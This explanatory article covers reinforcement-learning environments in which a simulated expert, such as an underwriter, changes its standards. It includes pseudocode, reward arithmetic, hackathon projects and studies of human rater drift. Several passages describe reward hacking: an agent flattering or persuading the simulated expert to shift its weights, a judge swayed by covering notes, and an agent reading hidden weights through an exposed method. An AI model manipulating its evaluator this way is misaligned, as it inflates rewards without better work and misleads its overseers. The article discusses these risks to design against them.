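# Simulated domain experts with changing standards as reinforcement learning environments

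## What a simulated expert is and why its standards would change

A simulated domain expert is a computer program, today usually a large language model, that plays a specialist such as an underwriter, a physician or an editor. Developers use them to train AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks. The agent works for the simulated expert, receives comments and a score, and over many repetitions learns to produce work that scores higher. Some developers also change the expert's requirements partway through, reasoning that real clients and supervisors change theirs.

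Suppose an agent has to draft a memo on whether an insurance company should cover a warehouse, and at what price. A simulated underwriter reviews each draft (a real underwriter decides which risks an insurer accepts and on what terms). The first draft leaves out the warehouse's past claims, and the simulated underwriter asks for them. The second draft lists the claims but proposes a price that doesn't follow from them. The third draft gets the price right, but the simulated underwriter now requires a source for every figure, which it hadn't mentioned before. An agent that has learned one fixed way to write memos will fail here. To succeed, an agent has to notice the new requirement and apply it to the whole memo, including paragraphs that had already passed.

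### Environments, episodes, rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The environment is the program the model acts in. In the warehouse case, it contains the claims files, the simulated underwriter and a rule that turns the final verdict into a number. An episode is one attempt, from the assignment to the final reward. The next episode starts over, perhaps with a bakery instead of the warehouse.

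The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is written π(a | h), the probability that the agent takes action a given the history h of everything it has seen and done so far in the episode. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, since its internal numbers, which training changes, determine how likely each possible next piece of text is.

An environment, unlike a list of exam questions, keeps its state from turn to turn, so what the agent sees next depends on what it did before. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used training library, distinguishes environments from tools on this basis, since each tool call is independent of the last. *From Responses To Trajectories*, by two of the company's engineers (Rasul and Paniego, 2026), describes this kind of training as the latest stage in a sequence. Developers first trained models on demonstrations,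 then on people's preferences between answers, then on rewards for single answers, and now on rewards for whole chains of actions and observations. A simulated expert only makes sense in the last of these settings, because it has to be able to reply.

A standard consists of the criteria by which an expert judges work, their weights and a pass mark. For example, the underwriter's standard might give a weight of 0.4 to a complete claims history, 0.4 to a price that follows from it and 0.2 to clear writing, with a pass mark of 0.8. The third draft meets all three criteria and scores 1.0. If the underwriter then adds a criterion for sources with a weight of 0.4, the other weights shrink in proportion. The same draft doesn't meet the new criterion, so it now scores 0.6 and fails. The reward therefore depends on the current standard as well as the text. The agent can't see that standard directly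 and has to infer it from the comments.

### The three jobs of a simulated expert

A simulated expert may set the task by writing the assignment and deciding what the work is for. It may converse with the agent by answering questions, commenting on drafts, and volunteering or withholding information. It may also score the result, which supplies the reward. One language model can do all three jobs, or developers can give them to separate programs, so anyone reading the evidence has to check which job a study was about. Unrealistic assignments make the agent practise work that nobody needs, while unrealistic conversation teaches it to rely on answers that a busy human would never give. A faulty score does the most direct damage, because training makes whatever scores well more common.

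*LotteryElicitationEnv*, a small training environment, separates the job of conversing with the agent from the job of scoring it. The agent offers pairs of lotteries to a simulated person, which is a mathematical formula rather than a language model, and the simulated person picks one from each pair. On its last turn, the agent must estimate two numbers that describe the person's attitude to risk and to losses. Simple arithmetic compares the estimate with the true numbers to produce the score, and the agent gets no reward before the end of the episode. The environment includes no specialist, real or simulated, and the person's preferences stay fixed throughout.

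### Four ways in which a standard changes or seems to change

An *external change* comes from outside the working relationship. For example, a school bans nuts, so a parent who approved of peanut butter sandwiches last week rejects them this week.

In *gradual disclosure*, an expert's standards stay the same, but the expert reveals them a piece at a time, so they appear to change. For example, a homeowner asks a decorator for white paint, rejects the first sample as too cold and the second as too shiny, and accepts a warm matt white, which is what she wanted from the start.

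In an *output-driven change*, the expert's standard changes because she has seen the work. For example, a couple ask an architect for an open kitchen. When they see the drawing, they realise that the smell of frying will reach the sofa, so they ask for a door. They only began to want a door after seeing the drawing, so they hadn't been hiding that preference from the architect.

An *agent-induced change* is a change in the expert's standards that the agent itself causes. For example, a customer wants a small, cheap car, but a salesman who benefits from selling large ones persuades her that only large cars are safe. She then judges every car by its size.

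The last two are hard to tell apart. An agent that chooses which drafts to show, and in what order, influences what the customer comes to want even if it never argues for anything. The distinction still matters because a developer would want an agent to cope with output-driven change without learning that changing the customer's mind is easier than doing the work.

The underwriter's sudden demand for sources fits all four descriptions. A regulator may have issued a new rule that morning. The underwriter may have wanted sources all along and assumed the agent would include them. The third draft may have contained a surprisingly high figure for flood losses, which made her wonder where the numbers came from. Or the agent may have praised its own references in every covering note until she gave them more weight than the soundness of the price. Her comment is the same in each case, but the agent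 should learn something different from it. If there was a new rule, the agent should put sources in every later memo. If she had always wanted sources, it should have asked about them before writing anything. If the flood figure prompted the demand, showing her a rough draft earlier would have saved a round of work. And if the agent persuaded her to value sources too highly, a sensible training scheme would withhold the reward.

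*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that predict the next state from the current state and an action. It includes the human user among the things such a model can predict, and the user's preferences and intentions among the variables that change during a conversation. If the expert's standard is part of the state, an external change alters it regardless of what the agent does, while output-driven and agent-induced changes alter it as a result of the agent's action. Under gradual disclosure, the standard stays the same and only the agent's information grows. The developer of a simulated expert has to decide which of these to program, and an environment that contains only one of them gives the agent no practice in telling them apart.

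### The hackathon call of March 2026

Snorkel AI, a company that develops training data, set simulated experts as a challenge at the OpenEnv Hackathon in San Francisco on 7 and 8 March 2026. OpenEnv is an open-source framework for building RL environments, which Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* documentation still labels experimental. The challenge, "Simulated Experts-in-the-Loop", was a sub-theme of self-improvement and carried a $10,000 prize. Its one-line brief was for an environment that "simulates interactions with real subject-matter experts, with changing requirements / preferences". This wording comes from a participant's copy of the event handbook, Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Hackathon Participant Guide*, because PyTorch's event notice, *OpenEnv Hackathon SF*, doesn't include the text of the sponsors' challenges.

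The line doesn't specify the expert's profession, what kind of change its standards undergo, or how to check that a simulated expert resembles a real one. Its place under self-improvement is also a little odd, since the other examples there are self-play games and exercises that get harder as the agent improves. Perhaps the idea was that an expert whose demands keep rising works as a curriculum, but the guide doesn't explain.

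Teams of up to three people had from 11.30 on Saturday morning to one o'clock on Sunday to build an environment. The judges gave 40 per cent of the marks for the environment's novelty and difficulty, 30 for storytelling, 20 for visible improvement in reward during training and 10 for the soundness of the reward and training set-up. None of these criteria required a comparison with a human specialist. That is reasonable for a weekend event, but a winning entry could show that an agent had learned to score well with a program without showing whether its work would satisfy a person.

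One project from the event, *Teaching Agents to Ask for Help*, nearly matches the sub-theme's title, though its page doesn't mention Snorkel AI. In it, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, learns to complete office tasks such as creating a workflow in a simulated web application. It may consult an "expert" up to three times per task. The expert is a much larger model, GPT-5.1, which has already analysed the code that checks the answers. The reward is 2.0 for finishing alone, 1.3 for asking after trying and hitting an error, and 0.8 for asking straight away. As the small model makes fewer formatting errors, the training program cuts the share of attempts with access to the expert from six in eight to four in eight, then to two in eight.

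So the expert's standard stays the same, and only access to the expert changes. The expert also exercises little professional judgement, because it has seen the answer key. The team reports that the share of completed attempts rose from 5.5 to 44.5 per cent over 29 training steps. Those figures come from the training tasks, and the page gives no result for the 29 tasks set aside for validation. The comparison with a run that had no expert is also unreliable, because two tables give conflicting figures for that run. One shows it ending with 22 completed attempts in a batch of 128, and the other lists its best result as about five. The run with the expert had 57, which is between about 2.6 and 11 times as many.

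In a neighbouring sub-theme, the company Patronus AI asked for consumer tasks in which data formats, policies and rules change. *DriftPA*, one of the entries, trains a personal assistant that books restaurants and answers email. Midway through an episode, the booking system renames a field from "party_size" to "guests", and the agent loses points unless it looks up the new format. This is a clear case of external change, but only the software changes, not an expert's standards for good work.

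### Simulated users before language models

Programs that stand in for people are much older than this. In the 2000s, researchers wanted spoken dialogue systems to learn by RL what to ask a caller and what to say next. RL needs many attempts, and *Investigation of Language Understanding Impact for Reinforcement Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2017) gives the usual reason for simulation, which is that learning from scratch with real users is impractical. The researchers therefore had programs called user simulators play the caller. User simulators had existed since at least 1997, and by June 2006 the field was large enough for Jost Schatzmann, Karl Weilhammer, Matt Stuttle and Steve Young to survey its statistical techniques in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*. *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems* (2026) still cites their survey.

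Some of these simulated users were tiny. The one in *Natural Language Generation as Planning under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning* (2016) is a table of probabilities that links the number of attributes the system has just presented to the user's next move. The user can follow the system's lead, do something else (such as add a condition) or quit. The probabilities did not yet come from real users, as a study to collect them was still in progress.

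*Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) describes a more elaborate simulator built by Schatzmann and Young. It starts from a random goal that the dialogue system can't see. The simulator keeps an agenda, a stack of things still to say, and updates it after every turn. This is gradual disclosure, because the goal exists from the beginning and the system uncovers it by asking.

Other researchers, including Eckert and colleagues (1997) and Levin and colleagues (2000), estimated their simulators from recorded conversations. *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) represents such a model as P(uₜ | u₍<t₎, s₍<t₎), the probability of the user's next utterance given everything the user and the system have said so far. The model usually predicts a "dialogue act", a label for what the utterance does, rather than its words. Someone must first label a collection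 of conversations by hand, and the simulator works only with systems that use the same labels.

Language models removed that restriction. They can write whole sentences on almost any subject, so a developer can simulate an oncologist or tax lawyer by writing a prompt. Li and colleagues describe two different ways of using them. In Simia, one language model plays the user, the agent and the environment, and it has produced more than 90,000 artificial steps of interaction from a handful of examples. Naous and colleagues took 384,000 existing human conversations and reversed the roles, so that a model learned to write the human's side. The second method bases the simulator on things people wrote, but those people were using a chat system, and a record of what they typed is very different from a record of how an underwriter judges a memo.

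### What a replacement would have to do

*Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* identifies the gap between simulator and human as the major limitation of this way of training. The 2017 study of language understanding suggests addressing it by training the agent first with the simulator and then having it continue to learn from real people. Doing the same with simulated experts is a modest and plausible goal. The more ambitious hope is that the simulation could take over most of the specialist's role, which is attractive because specialists' time is expensive.

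Snorkel AI is interested in simulation, but it has written that work with human experts is still the best way to get top-quality data. *Collaborative Gym* (2026), its article on human-agent collaboration, lists preferences, domain expertise and control as reasons many tasks still need a person. A program might imitate preferences if someone has recorded enough of them, and it might supply expertise where the underlying model has the knowledge. But even a good imitation doesn't keep a person in control, because when a program approves a memo, no person has approved it.

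The evidence must therefore show when a simulated expert can replace a real one, and for which part of the work: setting the task, conversing or scoring. This requires results from agents that trained with the simulation and then worked for real specialists, some of whom changed their standards along the way, because a rising reward inside the simulation can't answer the question.

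## How an environment with a changing expert is built

To build the warehouse environment, a developer has to write the assignment, the claims files and the tools for searching them. The developer also defines what the underwriter knows, how she currently judges a memo, how many drafts she will read and what makes her judgement change. Finally, the developer writes code that turns her judgement into comments and a reward, and resets everything before the next episode.

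### The assignment and its documents

The documents should contain something the agent can't guess. Snorkel AI's *Enterprise environments and training AI agents for real-world workflows* describes simulated companies for which domain experts write the "seed" files, the specifications that tasks and records are based on. For example, a language model may have learned that loan officers can typically approve up to $10,000, while the simulated company limits them to $1,000, so an agent that answers from memory gets the case wrong.

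The company's insurance environment has more than 50 database tables, 100 connected documents, 47 tools, 2,000 generated tasks and seven user personas. In one task, a 23-year-old applies for car insurance. The agent has to ask for missing details, check the customer and driving records, and look up the coverage rules. One invented rule requires a manager to approve any driver under 25, so the agent should refer the case even if the driver has a clean record. The grading covers the decision, compliance with permissions and approvals, the way the agent gathered its evidence, and the resulting state of the database, so an agent that announces a referral but never enters it in the system fails.

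Developers also need to know that a task has a solution. Snorkel AI runs an "oracle" agent through each workflow to confirm that at least one path works, then compares several strong models on the same task. If the models keep reaching different decisions, an expert reviews the case, because a record may be missing or two policies may conflict.

Real specialists therefore helped write and check this environment. Its simulated users may omit or revise information, but Snorkel AI doesn't describe any standard that changes during an episode. The company reports that a Qwen3-30B model trained there improved on general tests of multi-turn conversation and tool use. This result is early and comes from the vendor, and the tests don't measure whether an underwriter would accept the model's work.

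A changing standard makes it harder to guarantee that an episode is solvable, because the model must still be able to write a good memo in the drafts that remain after the change. A developer could check this with a scripted agent that reads the current standard directly. If even that agent can't produce an acceptable memo in time, the episode teaches the model only that some underwriters can't be satisfied.

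### What the simulated underwriter knows and says

The underwriter's hidden state has three parts. Her knowledge includes facts missing from the files, such as a flood near the warehouse two years ago, which she mentions if the agent asks. Her standard is a set of weights. Her patience is the number of drafts she will read, which is six here.

It is safer to store the expert's standard as numbers and use a language model only for the wording. If the model were just instructed to play an underwriter who becomes stricter about sources, the degree of strictness would be left to the model and might differ in every episode. Instead, an ordinary program calculates how many points the draft loses on each criterion and passes on any criterion where the loss is more than, say, 0.1. The language model turns that into a remark such as "I can't see where the flood figure comes from."

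In the pseudocode below, the weights apply to accuracy, brevity and sourcing, in that order.

```
reset(seed):
    task, files    = load_assignment("warehouse")
    w              = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)
    change_turn    = random turn from 2 to 4, drawn with seed
    turn, patience = 0, 6
    return observation(task, files)

step(draft):
    turn, patience = turn + 1, patience - 1
    if turn == change_turn: w = (0.4, 0.1, 0.5)
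    q       = measure(draft)          # three numbers from 0 to 1
    comment = underwriter_reply(w, q, files)
    done    = (patience == 0)
    reward  = w · q if done, otherwise 0
    return observation(comment, reward, done)

state():
    return w, change_turn, turn, patience     # for the developer

# one episode
obs = reset(seed=17)
while not obs.done:
    draft = agent(everything seen so far)
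    obs   = step(draft)
```

The three calls come from OpenEnv, the framework used at the March hackathon. Hugging Face's *Concepts* describes an environment as a server that the agent sends actions to. The `reset` call starts an episode, `step` carries out one action, and `state` gives access to the environment's internal variables. The agent receives only the observation, which here contains the assignment or the latest comment.

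This separation is easy to break by accident. In Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, the training program gives the agent every public method of the environment class as a tool, except `reset`. If a developer adds a public method called `current_standard` for debugging, the agent can call it and see the weights. Starting the method's name with an underscore prevents this.

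The reset between episodes also matters more than usual. If the program doesn't restore the weights, the next episode starts with an underwriter who already cares about sources, so the change at turn 2, 3 or 4 has no effect.

### Two drafts and one change of weights

A draft's score at turn t is w_t · q, the sum of its measured qualities q, each multiplied by its weight in w_t. Draft A is short but gives few sources. Draft B is equally accurate but longer because it cites its evidence.

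| Draft | Accuracy | Brevity | Sourcing | Score with weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Score with weights (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Draft A initially scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. After the change it scores 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Draft B rises from 0.78 to 0.86, so B now ranks above A, although neither draft has been edited. With a pass mark of 0.8, A now fails and B now passes.

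The underwriter's comments change accordingly. At the start, no criterion takes more than 0.1 off draft A's score, so she has no complaint about it. Draft B loses 0.15 for brevity, so she would call it too long. After the change, draft A loses 0.40 for sourcing, and she asks for sources. Draft B no longer loses enough on any criterion for her to mention it.

A smaller change in the weights would also reverse the order. The two drafts are equally accurate, so their order depends only on the weights for brevity and sourcing, and A stays ahead as long as the brevity weight is more than 1.75 times the sourcing weight. If the weights moved to their new values in ten equal steps, B would overtake A at the second step. A small drift in an expert's values can therefore change which draft she prefers, even though each score moves only slightly.

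### Coding the four kinds of change

The pseudocode above contains an external change, because only the turn number sets it off. The other kinds need different rules:

```
external:       if turn == change_turn: w = (0.4, 0.1, 0.5)
disclosure:     w = (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) from the start;
                no comment on sourcing before change_turn
output-driven:  if draft shows flood losses above $1m: w = (0.4, 0.1, 0.5)
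agent-induced:  if covering note praises brevity:
                move 0.05 of weight from sourcing to brevity
```

With gradual disclosure, draft A scores 0.55 from the first turn, even though the underwriter hasn't complained yet. The developer should therefore program the underwriter to answer honestly when the agent asks, "What will you be looking for?" Otherwise the agent can't learn that asking early saves work.

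With output-driven change, an agent that shows the flood figure in its first draft has five more drafts to add sources, while an agent that waits until the fifth draft to show it has only one more.

The agent-induced rule is the dangerous one. Suppose the weights are (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and the agent attaches four covering notes in praise of short memos. The weights move to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and draft A's score rises from 0.55 to 0.69 although the memo is no better. Training would make such notes more common. To prevent this, the developer can keep two copies of the weights, one that shapes the underwriter's comments and one that sets the reward, and let the notes change only the first. The agent can then still influence the underwriter, but it gains no reward from doing so.

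A real person's harsh verdict may also reflect a bad day rather than a changed standard. *An LLM-based Recommender System Environment* (Corecco, Piatti and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction in SUBER, an environment in which a language model plays a person who rates recommended films or books. To imitate lasting drift, SUBER adds noise to a rating and stores the altered rating in the person's history. SUBER gives the language model similar items from that history when it rates the next one, so the altered rating can influence later ratings.

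SUBER simulates a passing mood by changing the reward sent to the recommender without changing the history. One such rule lowers the rating of a film the person has just watched, since they are less keen to see it again. The program multiplies the rating by a constant between 0 and 1 raised to the power n/t, where n is the number of earlier viewings and t is the time since the last one. With a constant of 0.8 and two earlier viewings, a rating of 8 becomes about 5 after one unit of time and about 7 after four.

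The same division applies to the underwriter. A lasting change alters w, while a bad mood lowers one score by 0.05 without changing w. An agent that rewrites its memo after every low score will waste drafts responding to bad moods.

SUBER's version of lasting drift is crude, though, because random noise doesn't shift a person's taste from comedies to documentaries, or an underwriter's priorities from brevity to sourcing. The simulated raters are also film-goers and readers, not specialists. Fourteen human participants judged the simulated responses to ten pairings of a user and a film on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave 3.80 to Mistral 7B, SUBER's default model, 4.47 to GPT-4, and 2.87 to random ratings with explanations made up by a language model. These scores measure how plausible the responses looked to the participants, but nobody can check whether the ratings were right, because the simulated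 people don't exist.

*AIF-GEN* (2026) puts shifting preferences into training data instead of a conversation. It generates synthetic preferences between answers for cases such as personal tutoring, where a student's preferences change over time and through earlier lessons. Its 18 datasets are grouped into four collections with different patterns of change. Its experiments suggest that an RL algorithm has to suit the kind of change it faces, so success with one of the four rules above is weak evidence of success with another. In a 2025 workshop version, a language model checked the quality of the data and people checked a subset. The preferences were still synthetic, so this work didn't involve changes in a real person's standards either.

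### Writing a change as an edit

Three weights can't express everything an underwriter might demand. For example, she may forbid sending out a memo if any figure lacks a source, however good the rest is. *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications* (Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth, 2026) proposes a written specification, G = (Ψ, C, P), that separates such prohibitions from preferences. Ψ contains rules about when an action applies, C contains hard constraints and P contains soft preferences. A change of requirement is an edit to the specification, G′ = Δ(G).

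The agent consults this specification while it works. A filter called a shield removes any action that C forbids, so a new prohibition takes effect at the next step without retraining. A preference enters the reward as a penalty, r_G = r − λc_P, where r is the ordinary reward, c_P is the penalty for going against the preference, and λ weights the penalty. When the edit changes a preference, the agent may still need some retraining to perform well.

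The argument for this design is that people usually state new requirements as small, readable changes, such as "this tool now needs a supervisor's approval". Retraining a whole model to follow one new rule is expensive, and afterwards it is hard to tell which changes in behaviour came from the rule. Khandelwal and colleagues propose the method but don't test it, and they acknowledge that it fails if the program can't connect the words of the rule to what it observes. For example, a program can't filter out unsourced figures if it can't recognise a source.

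Recording each edit to a simulated expert's specification helps the developer. If the program stores "turn 3: sourcing from 0.1 to 0.5, new regulation", the developer can later check whether the next draft responded to that change. But an agent that can read the specification no longer has to infer anything from the underwriter's comments. Khandelwal and colleagues list inferring edits from corrections and violations as an open problem, and an agent working with a changing expert has to solve that same problem.

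### Announcement, timing and scoring

A developer can have the underwriter announce a change, for example by saying "From today I need a source for every figure." The agent then only has to follow the new rule and remember to apply it to the paragraphs it has already finished. If the change is silent, the agent has to notice that her comments emphasize something new. The change must still show in her comments, because if it affects only the final score, even a perfect agent can only guess.

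The timing of the change can be fixed or random. If the change always comes at turn 4, the agent can learn to add sources at turn 4 without reading the comments. Random timing prevents that, but the agent can still avoid learning to adapt if every change goes in the same direction. Suppose it can write only A or B, and the change happens in only some episodes. Always writing B earns more on average than always writing A if the change occurs in more than about 14 per cent of episodes. The reward would rise during training, and the developer might think the agent had learned to respond to the underwriter when it had only learned to cite everything.

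An agent scores higher by tracking the expert's standards when they change in different directions across episodes. Suppose half the episodes end with weights of (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and the other half with (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Under the second set, A scores 0.83 and B scores 0.70. An agent that always writes B now averages 0.78, while one that gives each underwriter the draft she currently prefers averages 0.845.

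The developer also has to choose whether the old or the new standard scores the final draft. If the agent ignores the change and hands in draft A, the draft scores 0.55 under the new standard and 0.83 under the old one, so using the old standard would reward the agent for ignoring the expert. The old standard could still be fairer if she had formally approved the memo before the change. Which standard ought to count is a theoretical question that programming can't settle. A compromise is to score each draft by the standard in force when the agent wrote it and average the results, which also rewards quick adaptation.

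The Hugging Face manual *Rubrics* explains OpenEnv's ready-made parts for such rules. `WeightedSum` combines criteria whose weights add up to 1, as in the two-draft example. `Gate` turns any score below a threshold into zero, which suits a strict regulation. `RubricDict` lets the program switch between sets of criteria during an episode. In the manual's example, the program switches according to a label in the observation, so a developer who wants to change the criteria without telling the agent has to keep that label out of the text the agent reads.

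`TrajectoryRubric` scores an episode only when it ends. One variant then credits each earlier step with part of the final score, and the earliest steps get the least. With six drafts and a discount factor of 0.9, the first draft receives 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of the final score. If the standard changed at turn 3, the first draft's credit is based on a standard that didn't exist when the agent wrote it.

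Lastly, the environment has to measure the draft's qualities. Code can count words and check whether each figure has a source, but judging whether an explanation is clear usually takes a language model. The model that plays the underwriter can do this, so that the score and the comments come from the same model. But its input also includes the agent's covering notes, and flattery in them may affect the score. A separate judge model can be given only the draft. The judge and the underwriter then need to use the same current weights on the qualities, or the underwriter will ask for sources while the judge still rewards brevity.

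Either way, the scores will vary a little. Hugging Face warns that a judge model may not give the same answer twice, and recommends storing its scores and setting its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Before the change, drafts A and B are only 0.05 apart. If the judge's ratings of the same draft vary by 0.1, the order can reverse when no standard has changed, and the agent can't distinguish this from a real change in standards.

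### How one training step compares episodes

Training uses these scores to change the model. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *grpo_trainer.py*, the code of Hugging Face's trainer, attributes it to the paper *DeepSeekMath*. For each task, the program runs a group of G episodes with the same model. Their outcomes differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random.

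The program then compares each episode with its own group. The manual of Hugging Face gives the formula:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of episode i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Âᵢ is called the advantage. Training makes the choices in an episode more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The underwriter's comments are part of the conversation, but as Rasul and Paniego point out, the program should train only on the text that the model wrote. Otherwise the agent would learn to write the underwriter's lines too.

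Suppose the underwriter's standard changes at turn 3 in all four episodes of a group. Two agents ignore her and finish with draft A, which earns each a reward of 0.55. The other two add sources and finish with draft B, which earns each 0.86. The average is 0.705 and the standard deviation is 0.155, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, and training favours the agents that listened to her.

Suppose all four agents hand in draft A, but the standard changes in only two episodes. The rewards are 0.83, 0.83, 0.55 and 0.55, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Although the agents behaved identically, training reinforces that behavior in two episodes and discourages it in the other two. If the timing of the change doesn't depend on what the agent does, much of this noise averages out over thousands of groups, but until then it slows learning.

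All episodes in a group should share one schedule of changes. When change is output-driven or agent-induced, its timing depends on the agent, so the episodes should instead share the rule that triggers the change and the random numbers it uses. If one agent then triggers a change at turn 1 and another at turn 5, the difference comes from their behavior and should count in the comparison. Different groups should have different schedules so that the agent doesn't memorize one.

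A developer could set the underwriter's schedule by adding a column of random seeds to the list of tasks. The trainer creates a separate copy of the environment for each episode, and Hugging Face's manual explains that `reset` receives every column of the task's row. The manual uses an extra column to choose between two games. With a seed column, every episode of the same task would get the same seed.

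*Teaching Agents to Ask for Help*, the hackathon project with the GPT-5.1 expert, deliberately gave only half of the episodes for each task access to the expert in one trial. In the other half, 85 to 87 per cent of attempts still contained formatting errors, and the team concluded that half of each batch taught the model almost nothing. When only some episodes in a group have help, the advantage partly measures which ones had it. The team mixed conditions because it wanted to wean the model off the expert, a reason that doesn't apply to a developer who wants to teach an agent to follow a changing standard.

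Two settings in the trainer can also keep the agent from learning about the change. The first is whether the reward gives partial credit. If it is only 1 for success and 0 for failure, all the early attempts after the underwriter changes may fail. Every reward in the group is then 0, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from that task. Partial scores such as 0.55 and 0.86 avoid this at the start of training, although Hugging Face found that 1-or-0 rewards gave a cleaner signal than partial credit in the word game Wordle and in Sudoku. The second setting is the limit on episode length, which counts both the agent's text and the environment's replies. If long drafts and comments reach the limit by turn 2, the episode ends before an underwriter due to change her mind at turn 4 does so.

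## Studies of how real experts' standards change

The simulated underwriter changes her standard when a line of code replaces her weights. To make her resemble a real underwriter, a developer would need to know when, why and by how much real experts change their standards. Psychologists, exam boards and software researchers have studied people judging one item after another, but most of those people were students, paid volunteers or examiners, not professionals reviewing an AI agent's work.

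### Criteria that change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the warehouse case. Nine people who use language models in their jobs tried out EvalGen, a tool for writing automatic checks on a model's output. The model's task was to extract named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. In sessions of 45 to 75 minutes, the participants marked outputs as good or bad, chose criteria for what counted as good, and thought aloud.

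Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output in which an extracted entity wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Although people need criteria to grade outputs, they work out what those criteria are as they grade, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*.

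Some of this may be gradual disclosure, since a participant who adds a rule about hashtags may have held it all along without thinking to write it down. That explanation fits the proper-noun rule less well, because both participants had applied the strict version before they relaxed it to suit what the model was producing. An agent whose drafts are always slightly flawed might lower a real underwriter's expectations in the same way, without trying to persuade her.

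These were real practitioners whose standards changed, but Shankar and colleagues supplied the task, and a study of nine people with no comparison group can't show how common or how large such changes are. The grades also didn't always match the participants' standards. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. A simulator trained on those grades would have learned a standard that the participant no longer held.

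### Judgements that shift as examples become rare

People can also change a standard when they are trying not to. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other group, that share fell in steps from 50 to 6 per cent after the first 200 dots.

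By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier said were not. The first group's judgements hardly changed, so tiredness and practice, which would have affected both groups, can't explain the shift. Levari and colleagues named the effect *prevalence-induced concept change*, meaning that people widen a category as its examples become rare.

They then tried to prevent this shift in a study with 91 students. They asked some to judge the same colour the same way throughout, and gave others the same instruction plus an offer of $10 if they finished among the five most consistent. Both groups still shifted. The model's coefficient for the difference from the stable group, which describes how the link between colour and answer changed over time, was 22.0 with no instruction, 27.8 with the instruction, and 15.3 with the instruction and the money. Asking for consistency therefore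 didn't help on its own, but adding money brought the coefficient about 30 per cent below its value with no instruction.

In their last study, the closest to professional work, 84 students played members of an ethics committee and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 per cent, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones than they had at the start. In *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization*, Dolan (2022) reports on a later study that found the same kind of shift in judgements of women's body weight.

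Suppose the underwriter spends a month reading an agent's memos. At first many contain a wrong price, and she ignores clumsy sentences. As the agent improves and wrong prices become rare, she may raise her standard and begin to treat a clumsy sentence as a serious fault.

Seeing fewer errors might instead make an expert less likely to notice them. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that when people search pictures for a rare target, they usually become more reluctant to say they have found one, so they miss more of them. An underwriter who hasn't seen a wrong price for weeks may likewise stop noticing wrong prices. Reviewing a memo involves both searching for errors and deciding what counts as one, so a developer can't tell from these experiments whether a real underwriter would become fussier or more careless.

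### Examiners who become stricter or more lenient

Examiners are a better source of evidence about specialists because they apply a written standard to many similar pieces of work, and exam boards have a strong reason to check whether they apply it consistently.

Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, studied examiners scoring third-year students on short clinical tasks in a practical exam at Keele University's medical school. Between live students, the examiners also scored filmed performances, and some saw a given film early in the session while others saw it late. On a scale from 6 to 27, the films averaged 19.9 marks when seen early and 18.6 when seen late. The 1.3-mark difference is about a third of the standard deviation of all the scores (3.7).

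The film was the same each time, so the difference came from the examiners, who had become stricter. Even so, Yeates and colleagues found no steady trend when they analysed all the exam's scores together, so the drift was too small or too irregular to show up in the ordinary records.

The earlier studies they review disagree on the direction of change. McLaughlin's team found that examiners became more generous by 0.88 per cent per station, which adds up to 8.8 per cent over a ten-station exam. Hope and Cameron found that examiners became stricter, with scores falling by 3.27 per cent between the first and last groups of students. A third study found no general drift. All three used only ordinary exam records, so they couldn't rule out that the students had changed instead.

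Changes in school examiners' standards are mostly small. *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009), a University of Bristol report, compared markers' scores in England's 2008 national English writing tests with marks agreed by an expert panel. In most comparisons, severity didn't change significantly. But on the shorter of two writing tasks, experienced markers had become a quarter of a mark more lenient by the fifth check, and new markers half a mark. Both groups had started out stricter than the panel, so this drift brought their marks closer to the panel's.

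Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, similarly found that the severity of essay markers drifted towards the average over five successive periods. In cases like these, the official standard stays the same and the markers get better at applying it. A simulated expert modelled on them would judge the first few drafts inconsistently and then become more consistent, whereas the underwriter in the pseudocode is completely consistent until the turn when her standard changes.

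Experience doesn't seem to prevent drift. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) found that new markers, experienced markers and team leaders were about equally accurate and changed in similar ways over time, though individual markers' accuracy varied significantly. An average can therefore look stable while one marker becomes stricter and another more lenient, and a simulator fitted to that average would not behave like either marker.

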